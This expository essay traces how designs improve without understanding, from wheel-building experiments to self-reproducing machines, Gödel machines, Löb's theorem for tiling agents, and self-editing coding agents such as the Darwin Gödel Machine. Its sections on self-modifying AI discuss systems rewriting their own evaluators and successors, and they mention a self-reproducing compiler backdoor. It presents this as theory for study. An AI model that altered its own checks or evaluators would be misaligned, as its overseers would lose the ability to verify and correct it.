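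After the trials, each participant judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs tested the effect of inertia and five the effect of the centre of mass. Guessing would give an average of 3.3 correct answers. The first generation averaged 4.60 and the fifth 4.47. Later participants had better wheels but showed no better understanding of them on this test than the people who started the chains. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes a commentary by Rachel Kendal of Durham University, who noted that even students of physics or engineering did not find the task intuitive.

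Perhaps understanding failed to grow because participants could see what the previous person had done but not why. To test this, the researchers ran another 14 chains in which each participant also wrote a short theory of what makes the wheel fast and passed it on. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding again hardly changed, although the last generation did slightly better on the test than the last generation in the chains without theories.

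Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 participants who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, six received one that covered both, and 18 received something irrelevant. Those told about inertia mostly tried compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the inertia questions than people who had inherited no theory, but worse on the others. The pattern was reversed for those told about the centre of mass. Participants with a partial theory focused on the part of the problem it covered, and their gains on that part roughly cancelled out their losses on the other.

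### How much the wheel builders understood

In the wheel experiment, designs improved without any growth in participants' measured understanding. Participants did have some understanding, since even the first generation beat chance on the test. They also didn't choose settings at random. Their wheels usually had the centre of mass either on the axle or up and towards the downhill side, which is the useful direction. The researchers said this tendency must have sped up the improvement, but they could not tell whether it came from school physics, everyday experience or some built-in sense of how objects move. Boyd's summary, in ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?*, is that intelligence matters for human adaptation "but it is not enough."

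A group led by the psychologist François Osiurak repeated the wheel experiment in Lyon and drew a very different conclusion. The group emphasises technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects without putting the reasoning into words, and to apply what one learns to new situations. According to Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, the Lyon group found that people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better, even when nobody had passed anything on to them. Reproducing an earlier person's wheel could also improve a participant's technical reasoning. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* describes the Lyon result as showing that understanding the technology's structure helped people improve it.

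If this is right, selection gets too much credit. Copying explains how a good setting survives once someone has tried it, but someone has to try it first. A person with a feel for how things roll may try the promising settings first, and may be unable to explain why. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, made a related point after an experiment in which people made and improved baskets. Participants who had never made a basket had to predict what their actions would do before they had anything to copy, and someone who finds a finished tool may have to infer how it was made.

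The test of understanding may also have measured the wrong thing. Högberg and colleagues ran the experiment a third time, in Gothenburg, with 90 participants in 18 chains. They noted that participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing pictures of them. In Gothenburg, test scores had no clear relation to wheel speed. But when the researchers graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4 for correct information, the grades rose over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels.

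That weakens the claim that understanding did not improve. It does not show that better understanding made the wheels faster, because building a fast wheel may itself suggest a better theory. Participants in every Gothenburg chain also passed on their theories, so a later participant could write a good one partly by copying.

The wheel is also easy to improve. It has four weights, a fixed track and an accurate timer, and nobody can add a fifth spoke or replace the wheel with something else. In all three versions of the experiment, the fourth generation came close to the maximum speed. Högberg and colleagues say participants eliminated bad settings until a good one was left, which they think has little to do with invention. They also suspect that starting with all four weights halfway out gave people a hint about where to look.

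Derex and colleagues saw the small number of variables as a strength, because people who cannot understand a wheel whose speed depends on two things are unlikely to understand a bow, whose performance depends on many. But having few variables also helps trial and error. With ten movable weights instead of four, the wheel would have about 62 billion settings, and 25 trials per chain would cover a far smaller share of them. An experiment with a simple wheel can't show whether reasoning or blind trial suffers more as a design becomes complicated.

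Evidence from real toolmakers is thinner but partly fills this gap. Harris, Boyd and Wood interviewed bow makers among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people of northern Tanzania, about their bows. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex report in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution* that the interviews suggest the bow makers have a limited understanding of how the relevant variables affect a bow's efficiency. This supports the view that people can make good bows without fully understanding how they work. However, the bow makers do have some understanding, and interviews would miss anything they know by feel but cannot put into words.

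### Separating reasoning from copying

The early wheel experiments compared speed with understanding, so they could show only whether the two rose together. Saral and colleagues instead varied how much participants could understand. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments, again in chains of five, with 30 chains for each version of the task.

One group set the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Another group adjusted four unlabelled sliders and never saw a wheel, but each setting paid exactly what the matching wheel would have, so they could still notice which changes tended to help. For the third group, the researchers shuffled the payments among the slider settings. A given setting always paid the same amount within a chain, but finding one good setting did not help participants find another, so they could only try settings and keep those that paid well.

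Payments rose from generation to generation in all three versions, including the shuffled one, where there was nothing to understand. In the first experiment, where the maximum payment was 40 pence, they rose by about 1.3 pence per trial with each generation when the payments were shuffled, and by about 1.6 pence with unlabelled sliders and meaningful payments. The main difference was that, with sliders, participants earned roughly 11 pence more per trial when there was a pattern to find.

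Part of that advantage came from luck. People like symmetrical settings, and a symmetrical wheel always rolls, so it pays 22.6 pence on average. Other settings average 8.4 pence because the wheel often gets stuck. Someone who liked symmetry would therefore have done well without noticing any pattern. To remove this effect, the researchers made one weight twice as heavy as the others and asked for the *slowest* wheel that would still reach the end. The advantage of having a pattern shrank to about 4 pence.

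In this second experiment, nearly all of the advantage came in the first three generations. The best settings now lay close to settings at which the wheel would not move, so a rough idea of the right direction led people towards failures as well as successes. A rough theory is most helpful when a design is poor and there are many ways to improve it. When a design is close to the best possible, people need to predict the effect of small changes, and the participants' theories were not good enough for that.

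Participants who could see the wheel earned no more than those with unlabelled sliders. They started with more useful settings, which would speed the wheel up in the first experiment and slow it down in the second, but the others caught up. This counts against the idea that improvement depends on a special ability to reason about physical objects. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that reasoning helps, and because the wheel was on a screen, the experiments couldn't test what people learn by handling one.

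Another follow-up, *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, tested the effects of passing on good and bad theories. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave the original wheel task to 200 people. Some received a correct theory, some a theory about only one of the two factors, some a misleading theory and some nothing. After five trials, 45% of those given the correct theory wrote it down, compared with none of the 40 people given nothing. But 30% of those given the misleading theory also repeated it, although they had just watched five wheels roll and seen the speed of each.

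People who received a theory tried about as many different settings as everyone else, but tried them in the part of the range that their theory suggested. On a final trial worth three times the usual payment, people given the correct theory or the inertia theory did better than those given no theory. People given other theories did about as well as those given none. So a good theory can help people do better than they would by trial and error alone, though five trials are rarely enough to discover the fully correct one. People can also keep believing a bad theory despite a fair amount of contrary evidence.

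Professional engineers can get stuck in the same way. In early aircraft gas turbines, designers fixed the blades to the central disc close to the part of the blade that sits in the hot gas. The disc overheated, so they had to make it from a steel that was heavy, expensive and less reliable. They took almost ten years to find the simple solution of putting more distance between the hot part of the blade and the point where it was attached.

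### What selection needs in place of a theory

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work on culture, concludes that cumulative improvement needs only the selective copying of successful solutions. This process has three requirements. Something must produce variation, meaning designs that differ from existing ones. Good designs must be retained so that later attempts can start from them. Finally, an evaluator must pick out the better designs reliably enough for the gains to outweigh the mistakes.

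Variation can come from random wiring, copying errors or a person's hunch. Each worked in at least one of the experiments, but some waste more attempts than others. The process must also be able to build the new design from the parts it already has. Arthur and Polak's program could join at most twelve parts at a time, so it could not build a large circuit directly. It first had to find smaller circuits that it could save and reuse as single parts.

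Designs can improve even when people don't always pass on their best versions. In the wheel chains, each person passed on their last two settings, not necessarily their best two. When Högberg and colleagues had some chains pass on the best two instead, they saw no clear difference, though with only six chains in each group they could have missed a small one. Still, a chain with one person per generation is fragile, because a single careless participant can lose the others' gains. Larger groups and more accurate ways of passing things on, such as teaching, make cumulative improvement more likely, while small isolated groups can lose skills altogether.

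The evaluator must be able to distinguish a poor design from a slightly less poor one, as well as recognise a finished solution. In the Avida runs where only EQU earned a bonus, the evaluator always judged EQU correctly, but it could not help the populations evolve EQU because every program they produced got the same score on the task.

An evaluator's errors matter more when good changes are rare. Suppose that one proposed change in 100 is a real improvement, and that the evaluator accepts 95% of the real improvements but also 5% of the other changes. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 95 of the 100 improvements and 495 of the 9,900 other changes, so about 84% of the accepted changes are not improvements. Now suppose that someone who partly understands the design makes the proposals, and one in five is a real improvement. Out of 10,000 proposals, the same evaluator accepts 1,900 improvements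 and 400 other changes, so only about 17% of the accepted changes are not improvements. Besides saving time, understanding the design therefore reduces how accurate the evaluator needs to be.

An evaluator also selects designs only for the conditions in which it tests them. The wheels all ran on the same track, so the inherited settings would have been a poor guide if someone had changed the slope or asked for a slow wheel. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that when materials or tasks change, people will often need to know why the old technique worked.

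In all of these experiments, the way of judging designs came from outside. Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs, Lenski's group set the bonuses, and the wheel builders were scored by a timer they had not chosen. None of the circuits, programs or chains of people could change how their designs were judged. A system that rewrites itself might be able to, and it would then have to determine whether the new way of judging was better than the old one.

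## Whether a program can describe itself and prove its own improvements

To predict what a change to itself would do, a program needs a description of itself. A complete description may seem impossible for any system to hold, because it would have to include itself. A complete map of a room, hung on the room's wall, would have to show itself, the smaller map on it, and so on without end.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

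The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar puzzle in lectures in 1948 and 1949. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus instructions for building it. The builder should therefore be more complicated than anything it can build, and a line of machines, each building the next, should get simpler with each generation. Yet today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

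Von Neumann answered with a design on paper for a machine that floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts come in fewer than a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, muscles that contract, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. A chain of girders stores information, with a side piece at a joint for 1 and a bare joint for 0. The machine has a constructor, A, which builds any machine from its description, using up the description as it goes. It also has a copier, B, which copies any description without interpreting it, and a controller, C, which switches A and B on and off.

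Now attach to this machine a description of A, B and C.

1. C switches on B, which turns the one description into three.
2. C switches on A, which follows one of the descriptions and builds a new A, B and C.
3. C attaches another description to the new machine and releases it. The old machine keeps the last one.

There are now two complete machines, each with its own description. The description covers A, B and C but not itself, which avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. The new machine still gets one because B copies it. A follows the chain of girders that holds the description as instructions, while B copies the same chain as plain data.

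Living cells also both read their DNA to build the cell and copy it for the next generation, though biologists discovered its double helix only in 1953. A description of a machine does nothing until a constructor reads it. The biologist Sydney Brenner, in a passage quoted in the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, stressed that the genetic script holds "only a description of the executive function, not the function itself".

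Von Neumann then added a device, D, that reproduction does not require. If A, B and C carry a description of A, B, C and D, they build offspring with a component, D, that the parent lacked. Somebody had to write D into the description, however, and von Neumann accepted that a description is as complicated as the machine it describes. Random errors can also change the description. An error in the part about A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error in the part about D gives it a different device, which it passes on. Selection can then preserve the better devices, as it preserved the better programs in Avida.

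Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so. Above the threshold the process can become "explosive", like Turing's atomic pile above its critical size. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate, and no measure of complexity better than counting parts. His argument shows that successive generations of machines don't logically have to degenerate, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine above the threshold will produce better ones, and no indication of how long that would take.

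### Programs that contain their own text

The same trick works in software. This two-line program, in the language Python, prints its own text exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name *s*. In that text, %r marks a slot for a quotation, \n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single percent sign. The second line puts a quoted copy of *s* into the slot and prints the result. So the program uses *s* once as a template and once as the data that goes into it. Thompson's compiler backdoor reproduced itself by the same method.

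In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene published a result now called the recursion theorem. For any procedure Q that takes the text of a program and some other input, there is a program P that, given an input *x*, does what Q would do with P's own text and *x*. Q might count the lines of the text, search it for slow loops, or write out an edited copy.

To build P, start with any program *t* that expects two inputs, and write fix(*t*) for the program that results from filling in the text of *t* as its own first input. Let R be the program that takes a text *t* and an input *x*, works out fix(*t*), and runs Q on fix(*t*) and *x*. Now let P be fix(R). Then

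P(*x*) = R(R, *x*) = Q(fix(R), *x*) = Q(P, *x*).

P can obtain its complete text because it holds one copy of R's text and a short rule for rebuilding the rest. A system can therefore contain a full description of itself, at least when the description is of a program's code.

A program can have access to its own code without anyone or anything understanding what the code will do. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program of a few lines can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first exception. Any programmer can follow each line, but nobody knows whether the program would ever stop, and giving it a copy of its own code would not help. An AI system with access to a file of its own weights is in a similar position. The file describes the model completely, but reading billions of numbers does not reveal what changing some of them would do.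 Predicting those effects requires a causal understanding of the model, which would have to be worked out from the description.

### The Gödel machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that would use its own description to prove that a change is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves. The machine's goal is a utility function, which is a formula for how well things go. A typical choice is the total reward it can expect from the present moment, *t*, to the end of its life, *T*:

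*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

where *r* is the reward at each moment and E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The machine works as follows.

1. It starts with an initial program made up of a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning method, and a proof searcher.
2. The initial program includes axioms, which are statements that proofs may take for granted. They describe what each hardware instruction does and costs, what the designer knows about the environment, the utility function, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the initial program itself. Including the program in its own axioms causes no regress, because software can contain a program that prints it.
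3. The searcher runs many small programs that propose a rewrite and write a proof line by line. The instructions available to them can add only axioms and statements that follow from earlier lines, so they cannot produce an invalid proof.
4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the proposed rewrite will give higher utility than keeping the present program, which would go on searching for other rewrites.
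5. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher.

The machine may not need to predict much to find such a proof. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher, it may be easy to prove that the gain is worth the brief time the rewrite takes, without calculating the utility of rewriting or of not rewriting. This would be recursive self-improvement, since a faster searcher finds the next rewrite sooner.

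The Gödel machine can also change how it judges changes, which none of the circuits or wheel builders could do. It may replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. This rule is clear, but it tends to preserve any mistake in the original function. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine rewarded for repeating one action as fast as possible, which might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

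### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses the concern that a system might miss a better improvement by accepting the first one it finds. It states that, for any formally specified utility function and consistent axioms, every rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows from step 4, where the machine compares the rewrite with continuing to search. The value of continuing already includes every rewrite the search might find later, so if waiting for a better one were worthwhile, there would be no proof in favour of switching now.

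"Globally optimal" here means optimal relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. The machine may never become the best possible program, or even find a rewrite. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, so a valid proof can lead to a harmful change.

The machine will be unable to make some good rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and explicit enough for a machine to check, leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine has to ignore a good change if no proof exists that it is an improvement, or if the proof is too long to find in the time available. It also cannot observe everything about itself while it runs. For example, the marker that tracks the current instruction moves as the machine tries to read it, so reading the marker changes its value. The machine can work out some of these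 values by analysing its code, but perhaps not all of them.

No one has built a Gödel machine that makes useful improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats the idea as a "theoretical endpoint". One obstacle is the time it can take to search for a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving shorter ones a larger share. He proved that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best such program would take by itself, but that factor can be enormous. If the best program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 possibilities, the factor is about 50²⁰, or roughly 10³⁴. A computer carrying out 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 300 million years to carry out 10³⁴ steps.

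The axioms are another obstacle, because someone has to state formally how the world will respond to the machine. Schmidhuber includes the usual axioms of probability so that the machine can reason about what is likely. This works mathematically, but the designer must still decide which possible environments to allow for. Writing such axioms for a robot in a kitchen would be much harder than writing them for a processor, whose makers know what each instruction should do.

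The limits of proof did not trouble Schmidhuber, who argued that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either." But engineers make many improvements without proof, as the programmer did with her stopwatch and test cases.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No automatic checker can correctly report, for every proposed rewrite, whether it will work. This follows from a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and Kleene's theorem gives a quick way to prove Rice's theorem.

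No checker can take the text of any program and always determine correctly whether that program matches orders to customers without errors. If one existed, someone could write a program P that obtains its own text by Kleene's method and runs the checker on it. P would then print nonsense if the result was "correct" and run a matching program that works if the result was "incorrect", so the checker would be wrong about P either way. The same argument works for any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs.

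The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or whether a program finishes a given task within a million steps, which can be checked by running it. It rules out a method that works for *every* program, but people can and do prove particular programs correct. It also depends on inputs and memory being unlimited. With fixed limits on both, a checker could in principle try every case, though this would usually take far too long. Schmidhuber defended his machine on similar grounds, since it has to deal with only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

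A checker can also avoid the problem if it is allowed to reject some good programs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes self-modifying systems that work this way. Anyone, including an AI model, may propose a change, but the change takes effect only if it comes with a proof that a small trusted program finds valid.

One of Amin's examples is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can modify its own rules. Normally (+ 1 2) gives 3 and (2 3 4) means nothing, because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes a number at the front of a list multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The system accepts this change because a proof shows that every expression that already had a result keeps it. It rejects a proposal to double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

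This is much easier to achieve than a Gödel machine, because the proof has to show only that the change preserves existing results, not that it is useful. Someone still has to judge whether multiplying in this way is a good idea.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A different problem appears when a program has to approve a successor that will itself act on proofs. Suppose a program acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it has to evaluate a switch to a faster version that follows the same rule. It cannot list everything the faster version will do, so it needs a general argument: the new version will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and therefore whatever it does will be safe.

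The last step needs T to prove that anything T proves safe really is safe. That seems harmless, but in 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that blocks it. Write □S for "there is a proof of S in T". Löb's theorem is that

if T proves (□S → S), then T proves S.

T can therefore prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. If T could prove this statement with "action *b* is safe" as S, for every action *b*, it could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. So a program with a reliable T cannot complete the argument, even when its successor reasons in exactly the same way.

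A program that uses a system T can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, if T consists of a smaller system, T₁, plus an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, the program can approve a successor that uses T₁. That successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on. A program that starts with 100 such layers can approve a line of 100 successors, but the last cannot approve another. The later programs may be much faster and better at finding proofs, but each accepts fewer proofs than the one before. This is a version of von Neumann's degeneration that affects what a machine can justify instead of what it can build.

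*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that will approve the construction of very similar agents, including agents with similar goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called these "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The most straightforward way of formalising such an agent runs into Löb's theorem, a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

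Schmidhuber's optimality theorem does not remove the obstacle, because it guarantees only that a rewrite is optimal if the machine finds the required proof. A rewrite whose benefits depend on trusting later proofs may have no such proof.

### Approving a successor nobody can predict

A program would not need the general argument about safe actions if it could work out everything its successor was going to do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained why it usually cannot, in a paper whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California where much of this work took place. If an agent could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor more abstractly, which Fallenstein and Soares called Vingean reflection,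 after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

People already do something similar. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its moves against the world champion, but according to the article *Vingean reflection*, they could be confident that it would play to win because they knew how it searched possible continuations of the game. In work on tiling agents, this becomes a rule that one may discuss a successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every action it takes has a certain property", and Löb's theorem causes problems for statements of this kind.

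Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, but studied proofs because they considered them the best available model of abstract reasoning. The usual theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, does not account for the agent's inability to predict a smarter successor in detail.

Simply letting a program trust its own future proofs can cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but can put it off until tomorrow. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Each later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in a model based on formal logic, simple designs either allow this "procrastination paradox"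 or cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites.

One partial solution, for a system that will need only a thousand rewrites, is to give it a thousand layers of axioms at the start. Another is to replace certainty with probability. In 2016 researchers at MIRI published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Over time, it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable, in a precise sense. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, it needs far too much computation for practical use, and it does not specify how an agent should act.

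A simpler option is to keep part of the system fixed. Turing argued that a machine's deepest rules could stay the same while others changed. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling agents, one reader preferred research that assumes a fixed upper level in the learning algorithm and lets everything below it become very powerful. That might make it easier to show that the system will behave well, but the system can never improve the fixed part. Amin allows changes even to the rules for accepting changes, provided they pass a check one level up, and lists the theory of repeated self-modification among the open questions.

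The importance of the Löbian obstacle depends partly on how many times a system rewrites itself and how bad a mistake would be. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of doing permanent damage, a system that makes a million rewrites has about a 37% chance of avoiding such damage. Ordinary testing can rarely show that a risk is that low, which is a good reason to want proofs. The case for proofs is weaker if the system can revert to an earlier version and something detects the damage in time.

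### Improvement without a guarantee

Rice's and Löb's theorems limit what a system can prove about a change before making it, but the system can still try the change and keep it if the results are good. Schmidhuber used this approach before he designed the Gödel machine. In his "success-story algorithm", a learning program changes how it learns, and at certain points the algorithm undoes any changes that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

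Schmidhuber turned to proof because testing can take too long. If success means total reward over a system's lifetime, fully testing one strategy takes the whole lifetime and leaves no time to try another. Practical tests therefore have to be shorter than the future they are used to predict.

The quality of the test also matters. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a system's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the evaluator is more reliable. Nearly all the research they survey uses an evaluator that the system cannot change.

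The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, uses scores on programming benchmarks in place of the proof Schmidhuber required. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve.

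## Programs that rewrite their own code and keep what tests better

A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite will help before making it, and nobody knows how to write such a proof for an AI agent. For example, a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another, as *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out. The practical alternative is to make the change, run the new agent on tasks whose results a program can check, and count how many it solves.

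Programmers could always have tested changes this way, but they lacked a good source of changes, since a random edit to a large program nearly always breaks it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits powerful AI agents with making such systems feasible. A model that can fix bugs in other people's software can also edit its own scaffold.

### Early self-editing agents

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example. One program writes solutions to other problems, and the quality of those solutions determines how the program changes. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, one agent designs others, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results in its next designs. These designs beat human-designed agents on several comprehension and reasoning tasks, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). But the designing agent never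 changes, so it doesn't get better at designing.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 removed this division. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the version with the best benchmark results edits the agent's code to produce the next version, which is then tested on the benchmarks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Hidden tests check whether the agent's code resolves each one.

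### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also edits itself, but it keeps its old versions so it can return to them. It starts with one simple agent, which has a model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands, and a crude editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. It then repeats five steps.

1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the starting agent. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chances fall as it produces more working children.
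2. **Find something to improve.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. **Make the change.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Test the child.** The child tries 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it shows that it can edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents try another 140.
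5. **Store the child.** If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In step 1, an agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total for the archive. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Every agent has some chance unless its score is already perfect.

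The model's weights stay fixed, so all the improvement comes from changes to the scaffold. The DGM also cannot edit the rule for choosing parents, the procedure for generating requests, or the tests. These parts serve as the fixed core that Turing described.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

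Many of the changes would make sense to an engineer. The editor gained commands to show selected lines and replace specific text. The agent also began trying a task several times and using a model to choose the best attempt. Two of the winner's ancestors scored worse than their parents, much as some successful lines in Avida passed through harmful mutations.

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the process mattered by removing or changing them one at a time.

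| Version of the process | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit made all the later ones harder. When the first agent made every edit, the best score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is evidence of recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that better coding agents were also better at editing agents. About 51% of the agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the first agent made every edit.

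This evidence has two weaknesses. The comparison holds the number of rounds equal but not the spending, since a run with the first agent making every edit cost only about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues also report repeat runs of the full system only on Polyglot, which is much cheaper to run. Three runs there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The evolved scaffolds also worked with other models, though the benefit varied widely. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the DGM had evolved its scaffold using OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the Polyglot changes may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that other models didn't have.

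### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search produces 80 variants of an agent, and each has exactly a 40% chance of solving any given task. The search tests each variant on 50 tasks. The average variant solves 20, but luck alone gives a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 3.5 tasks.

If the variants' results are independent, the best of the 80 will typically solve 28 or 29 tasks, an apparent success rate of about 57%. Compared with the first agent's 40%, this would look like a gain of 17 points, even though none of the edits made any difference.

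Testing each variant on 500 tasks would reduce the winner's expected score to about 45%. A remedy that needs fewer tests is to retest only the winner on new tasks. Its score would then average 40%, because its earlier luck has no effect on the new tasks.

The Polyglot results for the DGM follow this pattern. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent, which had not been picked for a high score, scored almost the same on both, at 14.0% and 14.2%. Luck may explain only part of the best agent's drop, since the edits may also have suited those 50 tasks better than the rest. The best agent still beat the first by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, compared with 24 points on the 50 tasks.

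### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The highest-scoring agent may also not be the best one to edit next, because it might solve many tasks through a tangle of special cases that makes further edits difficult. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which scores an agent by the results of its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 35%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 45%. If both have the same number of working children, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to choose A as the next agent to modify. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B, whose code seems to be a better starting point for further edits.

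The descendants' results are noisy too, especially when there are few results, so the HGM uses their successes and failures to estimate a range of plausible success rates for each line. It draws one rate at random from each range and chooses the line with the highest draw. A line with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is chosen again.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the HGM can only estimate the value from an agent's descendants, and a new agent has none.

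Wang and colleagues' best agent solved 56.7% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but this score is not comparable with the DGM's because they used a different model. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared the HGM and the DGM more fairly in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They ran both with the same starting scaffold and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 60 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Over three runs each, the HGM averaged 88.3% and the DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task.

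The HGM finished in about 16 hours, compared with 43 for the DGM. Both systems ran agents on tasks about 800 times, but the HGM spread these tests over roughly 60 attempted edits and the DGM over roughly 25. There was no clear difference in the quality of the final agents.

### Choosing changes without task scores

Ren and colleagues also asked whether a search could work without task scores. Their system, ELITE, published in November 2026, chooses changes by reading code. In each round, a model examines the current agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. The agent then makes seven copies of itself, each with one of the improvements. Simple automatic checks reject copies that do not run or that lack required functions. The model reads the remaining copies, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. If this agent passes stricter checks,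 it replaces the old one.

In one round, one copy could now report whether a command had failed, but it still timed out when the output was very long. Another copy could read long outputs but did not report failures. An agent that combined the two returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct failure code.

Ren and colleagues tested the finished agents on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks and on tasks from two benchmarks that none of the systems had used during the search.

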